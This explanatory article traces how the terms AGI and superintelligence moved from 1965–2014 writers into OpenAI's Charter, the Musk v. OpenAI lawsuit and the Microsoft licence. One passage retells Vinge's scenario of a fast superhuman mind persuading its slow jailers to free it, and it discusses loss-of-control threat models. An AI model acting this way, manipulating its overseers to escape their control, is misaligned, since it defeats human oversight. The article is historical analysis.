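# How fringe vocabulary for advanced AI entered corporate strategy and law

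## Where the words came from, 1965 to 2014

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and frontier model are names for very capable artificial intelligence (AI), some existing and some anticipated. AGI usually means AI with broad abilities at about the human level. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of the day. These terms now appear in company missions, contracts, share prospectuses and laws. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for everything federal law calls artificial intelligence.

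Between 1965 and 2014, mathematicians, programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers developed the ideas behind "AGI" and "superintelligence" outside business and government, in talks, essays and email lists that reached few people. The term "frontier model" is newer and comes from policy writing of the 2020s.

The early writers were describing something that did not exist yet, and no money or legal duty depended on their wording. Money or legal duties often depend on today's definitions, so it helps to ask four questions about each: what someone has to measure, who decides whether the result is high enough, what follows from that decision, and whether an outsider could check it. For a speed limit, all four have good answers. The measure is kilometres per hour, a police officer or, if necessary, a court decides, a fine follows, and anyone with a radar gun can check. For definitions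 of advanced AI, the answers tend to be worse, starting with the earliest.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked on German codes with the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he set a very high bar, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

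Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would by definition design machines better than any human engineer could, and those machines would be better designers again. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind, so that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Others had come close to the idea. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing in 1951 expecting machines to take control at some stage, and finds that Good described the runaway process in 1959, before he had a name for it.

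Good's argument depends on only one part of his definition, skill at designing machines. A program that was hopeless at law or conversation but designed machines better than any engineer would start the same process. The argument also assumes, though Good's famous passage leaves this out, that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. If they do, each generation gains less than the one before and the explosion dies out. Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore seems too strong. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, both took the idea seriously and later debated at book length whether a single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else in this way.

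Good had little interest in machines that only matched people. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on the dangers of AI, reprints Good's reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but guessed that if anyone could do it, then at double the cost the machine would probably be ultraintelligent. On this view human-level AI is barely a separate stage, which may be why it had no catchy name for another thirty years.

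Good's definition does badly on the four questions. It covers all intellectual activities but includes no test for any of them and no figure for "far". Good named no judge. The stated consequence is a prediction about the future of the species, with no duty or payment for anyone. An outsider could show that a machine falls short by finding one person who still beats it at one activity, but showing that it qualifies would take a contest in every intellectual activity. These gaps did not hurt the paper, because Good was stating the premise of an argument, which doesn't need a judge. A contract that pays out when a machine becomes ultraintelligent would need someone to decide whether that had happened.

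Good also wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later writers dropped. Barrat complains that people quoting Good usually leave out this clause and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The complaint is fair, although organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a web page of quotations, includes the opening sentence and cuts only the condition. The condition makes Good's promise depend on a control problem that he expected the machine itself to solve.

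In a biographical note for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept. Good's forecast was wrong, at least on timing, since he had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

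### The singularity and superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up Good's argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) predicted that within thirty years technology would create "entities with greater than human intelligence". Progress would then speed up so much that existing ways of thinking about the future would stop working, a point Vinge called the Singularity. He had already tried out the idea in a January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of a singularity in connection with accelerating technology in general, but Vinge's idea centered on superhuman intelligence.

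"Greater than human" is a much looser standard than Good's. It does not specify which humans, which activities, or whether the thing has to be a machine. Vinge listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, people joined so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. What counts as "greater than human" therefore depends heavily on whether the human in the comparison may use tools, which Vinge did not specify.

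Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He used a dog to explain the difference. However much its mind were sped up, a thousand years of dog thinking might never produce one human insight.

Vinge worried even about the weak kind of superhuman machine, which would only think faster than people. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine would work, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He thought laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Good's docile machine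 made little sense to him, because such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

These are arguments from analogy, and Vinge admitted that analogies were all he had for what comes after the Singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based mostly on the trend in computer hardware. But he allowed that if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the Singularity might never happen.

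The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word superintelligence the definition that most later writers start from. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The intellect could run on a computer, a network or a dish of brain tissue, and might or might not be conscious. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), posted to a mailing list that August, gave almost the same definition and repeated the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, including the example of the dog.

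Bostrom's definition differs from Good's mainly in the word "practically". Good's machine has to surpass people in every field, while Bostrom's can fall short in a few and still qualify, so someone has to judge how many exceptions are too many. Bostrom also included wisdom and social skills, which are among the hardest abilities to measure. But he did use the definition to rule out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects and do worse than a person in many fields. For instance, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

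Even Bostrom's own wording varied. In an essay for the website Edge, he made the comparison with the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain" rather than "practically every field". The change mainly means that readers must judge which domains are significant instead of how many exceptions to allow, although it sounds stricter.

### AGI, coined twice

AGI is the youngest of the early words, and two people came up with it separately.

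Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that tiny self-copying factories and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race. He argued that people limit the scale of military production because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Without them, two roughly equal rivals could build up weapons so fast that each would feel pressure to start building first, and perhaps to strike first.

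Gubrud's definition fits that concern. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, only able to replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Like Good, he expected machines to stay at human level only briefly, because a machine that matched a person would never tire and its copies would not need twenty years of schooling.

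Gubrud's definition does better on the four questions than anything Good, Vinge or Bostrom wrote. Someone could in principle pick a job in a factory or on a general staff and check whether it still needs a person, though an outsider would have trouble getting access to the general staff. OpenAI's later definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, is closer to Gubrud's than to the one used by the people who popularized the term.

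Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that its working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He also considered "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using. But he objected that the term made all other AI "weak", which was unfair to a champion chess program, and that philosophers already used it, following John Searle, when discussing whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

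So Goertzel emailed friends, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested artificial general intelligence. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he was less sure and thought it might have been another friend, Peter Voss. One attraction was that the term echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to capture. Goertzel never loved the term and had doubts about each word in it. He thought that not all such systems would be "artifices" or tools, that no real intelligence is fully general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence means. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

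The term AGI marked a contrast with what its users called narrow AI, programs that do one specialised task such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. At first it named a kind of work more than a kind of machine. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) say that a body of research had lacked a name and that they are giving it one. A later introduction to the field, Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, still describes AGI as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. In that sense AGI is a field people work in, like chemistry, and not something they can achieve. Contracts and company missions need AGI to mean a threshold that a system crosses, and the people who popularised the term had not settled where that threshold was.

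The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the software they hoped for as a program that could solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and run itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. This description does not mention matching humans, and elsewhere the chapter argues that human intelligence is not all that general. It also includes an inner life, which Gubrud had dismissed as unnecessary. A battle-planning system with no feelings could therefore meet Gubrud's definition but not this one.

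The question of which humans AGI should be compared with came back much later. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg now separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole human range up to new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects three to six years between the two, though both are called AGI.

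### How other researchers saw them

Most AI researchers avoided these ideas. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as though it were like building a perpetual motion machine. Legg told TIME that many people found talk of AGI and its risks "completely bonkers". He had forecast an even chance of human-level machines by 2028, and by his account Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured researchers, thought the forecast "pretty crazy". They changed their minds in 2023.

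The profession responded more formally in 2008 and 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, ran a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel represented mainstream AI research. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun among its members. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. About five years later, Bart Selman, one of its two chairs, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. By then many researchers had changed their views, mainly, according to Selman, because machine perception had finally started to work.

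The outsiders were right to think the subject worth taking seriously, but their own systems did not convince others of this. In the 2000s the sceptics had the stronger engineering argument. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their own book had been "terribly successful yet", and that many of the contributors had to be wrong because they contradicted one another. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2006 workshop, announced in its preface that the "AGI Winter" was thawing, but its evidence was more detailed designs and some early experiments, including one that taught a simulated creature to play fetch.

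### The lists, institutes and conferences

The profession was uninterested, so the words circulated outside it. Bostrom posted his definition to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, people who hope to change the human condition through technology. Smaller lists split off from it. In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, announced one for "Singularitarians" and published its charter, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*. Every new member needed approval, although the standards would be relaxed for "any random millionaire". The list was not meant to introduce people to advanced technology, and beginners who broke the rules would be gently referred back to the Extropians. The charter also excluded the question of whether a future is "desirable in principle", and nearly all philosophy and ethics.

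SL4, a later list, also usually favoured advanced topics over "rehashing the basics", as Yudkowsky (2002) explained when announcing its first online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. By then he was a research fellow at the small Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the Extropy Institute lent the server for the chat. The overlaps continued when *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message to a neighbouring philosophy list, directed readers to Less Wrong, a blog backed by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and effectively run by Yudkowsky. Goertzel's circle held a workshop in 2006, with a panel on how to ensure "responsible AGI", and an annual AGI conference from 2008. The Singularity Institute ran public summits, and the press release in Fox (2008), *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, presented Intel's chief technology officer as the headline speaker.

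Rules like these let people write in shorthand. A member who typed "superintelligence" could count on readers to know Good's runaway process and Vinge's prisoner with the slow jailers, to accept without argument that such a machine was possible, and to assume that nobody yet knew how to control it. Outsiders lacked this background and would most likely have pictured an angry robot. The Singularity Institute, however, was explaining that an indifferent machine was the likelier danger, because it might want the scarce resources that people need to live.

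The shorthand also hid disagreements and even changes of mind. The 1999 charter was for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". The institute later aimed to make the consequences good. The programme had more or less reversed but the vocabulary had not changed, so a reader could not tell from the word "Singularity" alone whether a writer wanted to hasten it or feared it. Yudkowsky eventually decided that to attract new people he had to go back and explain all the basics he had once kept off the lists.

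Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) did much to explain superintelligence to the general public. It kept the breadth of his 1998 definition, an intellect far ahead of people in nearly every domain, and was mostly about what could go wrong. Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described the book as a "dense meditation" that had unexpectedly become a best-seller. By then Legg had already brought the term AGI into business, having founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build it.

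## AGI as a company's mission: DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's founders presented AGI to investors as a two-step business plan. In 2010, Hassabis told venture capitalists that the company would first solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He recalled at Stanford that people were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

DeepMind's founders met their backer through the small circles that had kept using the term AGI. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis also gave a talk in San Francisco that August on approaches to building AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, which describes the talk in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, had to explain the term to its readers.

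AGI's bad reputation seems to have helped DeepMind raise money from Thiel. *Book review*, another account of Mallaby's book, reports that he was comfortable investing partly because the company was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer rightly calls the second reason bizarre, since few AI researchers took AGI seriously at the time. None of these investors needed a definition of AGI, because their shares would rise or fall with the company whatever the term turned out to mean. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

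### OpenAI's founding announcement

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In their announcement, the founders said their goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit. They also wrote about "human-level AI", which in the extreme case would match people on virtually every intellectual task, but they did not use the term AGI.

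The announcement now exists in two versions. According to *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a press release published that day by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website. The copy on the site today (OpenAI, 2015) has the original date but only "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording made safety a limit on how widely to spread AI, and readers of the current page can't tell that the limit was there, though the change may have been meant only to tidy a clumsy phrase.

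### The Charter's definition

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter of principles that made it the company's official mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019.

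"Highly autonomous" suggests software that works without constant supervision, but OpenAI did not say how much autonomy is enough. Even a measure such as how long a system runs before a person has to step in would need a threshold. Autonomy also depends partly on permission. The same program might only make suggestions at one firm and run unattended at another, so a company could delay reaching AGI by requiring human supervision.

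"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or mention cost. A program could write better legal briefs than the average lawyer but worse ones than the best. The AI researcher Katja Grace and colleagues used a more careful definition in a survey of experts that began in 2016, requiring machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

"Most economically valuable work" is the most clearly measurable part of the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, and the biggest change from Good and Bostrom. Governments publish figures on jobs and wages, so an outsider can at least find out what work people get paid for. But the definition leaves out unpaid work, so looking after a child counts if a nanny does it and perhaps not if a parent does. It never mentions learning or understanding, and because OpenAI wrote "systems" in the plural, a thousand specialised programs might qualify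 together. The definition therefore barely requires generality, which was the point of the term when Goertzel popularised it.

The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition, then explained that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. That is a different standard, since software could take over most paid work and still be worse than people at many other things.

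The economic approach is older than OpenAI. The timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* traces it to the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who in 2005 proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Nilsson's test would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. In 2014 Vincent Müller and Bostrom used a similar standard when they surveyed experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the term AGI because it would have associated the questionnaire with certain groups.

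The OpenAI Charter cites nobody, so Nilsson is a forerunner and not a proven source. His test can be scored at any time as a percentage of jobs, say 12%, while the Charter's definition is either met or not. Nilsson required machines only to do the jobs acceptably, not to outperform people as the Charter does. He also argued for general-purpose systems that could learn any job, rather than a separate program for each.

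The answer depends on how someone counts "most". A hypothetical economy has 100 people who all work the same hours. Sixty do physical work for $20 an hour and forty do desk work for $30, so each group earns half of all wages. The statistics office lists 50 occupations, 30 of them desk jobs. A new system beats people at all desk work but can't do any physical work.

| What is counted | Desk work's share | Is it AGI if physical work counts? | Is it AGI if only desk work counts? |
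|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50% | No, just short | Yes |
| Hours | 40% | No | Yes |
| Occupations | 60% | Yes | Yes |

If desk workers then get a raise of one dollar an hour, their share of wages rises to 50.8% and the system becomes AGI by the wage count, though its software has not changed. If firms then use the system to push desk pay down to $29, the share falls to 49.2% and the system stops being AGI. Anyone using the definition seriously would have to fix a base year, which OpenAI did not do.

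### The promise to stop competing

Along with this definition, OpenAI made a promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. Details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

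"Success" here means building AGI, so the trigger is only as clear as the definition of AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI", the lower of his two bars, at over 50% before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%. If minimal AGI is enough, and one careful rival accounts for most of that chance, the condition has roughly been met. If AGI must outperform people at most paid work, including physical work, the odds are presumably much lower and OpenAI can carry on. Legg's forecast also covers anyone who might build it, including OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether a particular rival is ahead.

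OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, and outsiders cannot check its judgement. A defence of the loose wording is that the promise was voluntary and concerned a technology nobody had seen, and an exact trigger written in 2018 would probably have been wrong.

A bigger problem, if I. J. Good's argument is right, is that the trigger could come too late. A system that excelled at AI research might start a runaway process of improvement while still falling far short of humans at most economically valuable work. Someone worried about a race would want a trigger based on that one skill, but the Charter's definition counts it as only one kind of work among many, alongside bookkeeping and plumbing.

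### How the mission changed

OpenAI did not always use the Charter's wording. Nine days after a copy of the Charter was archived, Jack Clark, the company's strategy and communications director, told a House committee that the goal was to ensure "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity (Clark 2018). OpenAI's later web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In a 2025 essay, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That standard would be easier to meet than the Charter's, because the system only has to match people, and in "many" fields instead of most.

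OpenAI's mission statement carried the most legal weight on its tax return. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission there every year, and the tax authority can use these descriptions to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax-exempt status. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains this rule and collects the statements for 2016 to 2024. The early ones use the phrase "digital intelligence" from the founding announcement. OpenAI changed this to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in 2021, and in 2022 it added that this AI should "safely" benefit humanity. For 2024 it replaced the whole text with a single sentence, which says its mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity.

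AGI reached OpenAI's tax return six years after the Charter, without the Charter's definition. The 2024 rewrite also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there from the start. Most of the attention went to the removal of "safely", which had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier ones mentioned "safe AI technology". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly wrote that every earlier filing had included "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts professor who noticed the change, argued that it will be hard to hold the boards to safety if the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal. Ebrahim seems right about accountability, because regulators look first at the formal mission, although OpenAI still has safety commitments in the Charter.

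*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, repeats the mission but uses the term AGI only twice, against twelve times in the Charter, and does not define it. It omits the Charter's promise to stop and assist. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" until serious safety problems are solved. This is a weaker commitment, since OpenAI could work with a rival while still competing with it. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the new text as more political and more concerned with the present. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

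### Musk v. OpenAI

In his first complaint, in 2024, Musk tried to get a court to apply the term AGI to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, alleging that it "is an AGI algorithm" (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*). The label mattered because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. His best evidence was that Microsoft's own researchers had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

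Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI cited a Microsoft paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", to argue that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. The paper is weak support for that argument because it called GPT-4 an "incomplete" version of AGI and used a different definition from OpenAI's. It defined AGI as a system with broad abilities, such as reasoning and planning, at or above human level. GPT-4 arguably came close to that, but in 2023 it was nowhere near meeting OpenAI's definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Musk had a stronger argument about who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The licence left that decision to OpenAI's board, and he alleged that the members who joined after the board fired and then reinstated Altman in November 2023 lacked the expertise and independence to make it.

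In a federal complaint filed in August 2024, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4, two of its variants and OpenAI's next models were AGI. Granting the request would have required a judge to choose a definition of AGI.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers never had to rule on whether any model was AGI. Her main order on which claims could proceed, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al*, is about promises and money. She dismissed Musk's false advertising claim, for instance, because he had helped write the December 2015 statements that he said were misleading. In January 2026, she sent to trial the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

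AGI came up constantly at the trial that spring, but no one defined it. Musk testified that OpenAI's for-profit arm was supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but again there was no test for when that had happened. Both Musk and Altman said they had wanted to develop AGI safely for everyone, and each side accused the other of trying to control it, according to SecurityWeek. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI, Rocket Drew reported in The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*.

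That was sensible for a case about a charity's promises, but the public heard little about why the founders had thought AGI needed a charity. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

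### Attempts to measure AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale that rates systems on how well they perform and how general they are. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT, got the lowest general rating, "emerging", meaning roughly as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Morris and colleagues counted only non-physical tasks and treated autonomy as a separate question about how people choose to use a system, which fixes two of the Charter's problems. However, they did not supply the set of tasks, so the ratings were still judgments.

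In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had its own five-level scale for progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents that act for a user, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI told staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. The levels describe kinds of product and don't specify what a system must score to reach them, so they work better as a roadmap than as a measurement.

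*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this in ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies many IQ tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, about 57%.

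The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got close to full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but nothing for storing long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned from experience. A system with that one gap and full marks elsewhere would score 90%. Whether such a system is nearly AGI or not AGI at all depends on how much of a person's usefulness comes from learning on the job, which the equal weights don't measure. But outsiders can run the tests and argue about the weights, which they could not do with the Charter.

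### Whether the term is worth keeping

Some critics object to AGI as a goal, even with a better test for it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also think that aiming at generality lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and who should benefit. They prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. OpenAI alone has published at least three definitions of AGI, which supports the first complaint.

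In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection, arguing that no level of ability will bring sudden effects once a system reaches it. A nuclear test is visible at once and changes what a country can do the next day, whereas AI affects the economy only as organisations adopt it, which in their view takes decades. A definition of AGI based on economic impact can therefore be confirmed only in hindsight. If they are right, AGI won't arrive at any particular moment, which is a problem for promises and contracts that depend on when it does. Their argument is weaker for a system that can speed up AI research inside the company that built it, because such a system could have large effects with little adoption elsewhere.

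François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, accepts that automating most paid work is a useful goal but denies that it measures intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted to replace "AGI" with "human-level AI", arguing that human intelligence is specialised.

The best argument for the term AGI comes from safety. In 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that existing AI lacked generality, and that generality would change the safety problem. Engineers can check a chess program against the situations it will face, but they can't do this for a system that works across many contexts nobody predicted. The argument requires only that more general systems are harder to check in advance, which holds up well, and it doesn't need a threshold for what counts as AGI. A loose goal was also enough to get people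 like Legg working on the subject when most of their colleagues thought it was silly. The lack of a threshold causes trouble mainly when somebody has to act on the day AGI arrives.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was one of two insiders who proposed alternatives to "AGI". In 2016 he suggested "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He reasoned that AI could do this while lacking many human abilities, and that a funder worried about the consequences should care about those cases too. The term can therefore cover an AI that is a brilliant researcher but can't do plumbing. It is hard to apply in advance, however, because nobody can confirm a new industrial revolution until it is well under way.

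Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dropped "AGI" in 2024 because he thought it had too much "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI", the phrase Clark had used in Congress, and described it much more fully. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It would not need a body, so the description leaves out physical work.

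An outsider with access could look for most of these properties, which makes this the most concrete definition an AI company has offered. The new name sounds more modest than AGI, but the definition sets a far higher bar. The Charter's AGI has to beat people at most paid work, while Amodei's system has to beat the best people alive in most fields, which is close to what Bostrom called superintelligence in 1998.

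## AGI as a contract term: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2025, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology covered only what OpenAI developed before AGI. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no right to use it, despite investing more than $13 billion in the company. A term from a mission statement therefore determined who could sell some of the world's most valuable software. The two companies rewrote the terms several times, each time changing the definition of AGI, who judged whether OpenAI had reached it, or what would happen if it had. They never published the full contract, so the public knows it only from announcements, leaks and court documents.

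### The pre-AGI licence

The clause was part of an unusual company structure. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit company, which it called "capped-profit", under the control of its nonprofit board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money in the first round, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, by co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", because building a product would mean changing its focus. The profit cap limited how much money investors could take out, and the licence excluded AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the New York Times later reported that the exclusion was meant to prevent Microsoft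 from misusing AGI.

OpenAI also kept some discretion over weaker systems. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, quotes Brockman saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission.

Brockman's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person could, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". The Charter, then 15 months old, had defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A system could meet one description and not the other, and that difference could matter far more in a licence than it had in a mission statement.

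OpenAI left the decision to its board. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a page on OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." The page used the Charter's definition of AGI, and Fanatical Futurist (2023) pointed out that the board had six members. The clause therefore made clear who would decide and what would follow, but it included no way to measure AGI and no way for outsiders to check the board's decision.

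The board's freedom had a safety advantage because directors could act on something alarming in a new system even if nobody had written that danger into a formula. OpenAI's rules also barred directors with a financial stake in the company from voting when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

Microsoft probably accepted the clause because AGI seemed remote and the company expected to profit in other ways. Harry Shum, its head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the real profits to come from selling OpenAI cloud computing. She did not think the profit cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", since it was larger than 90% of public companies.

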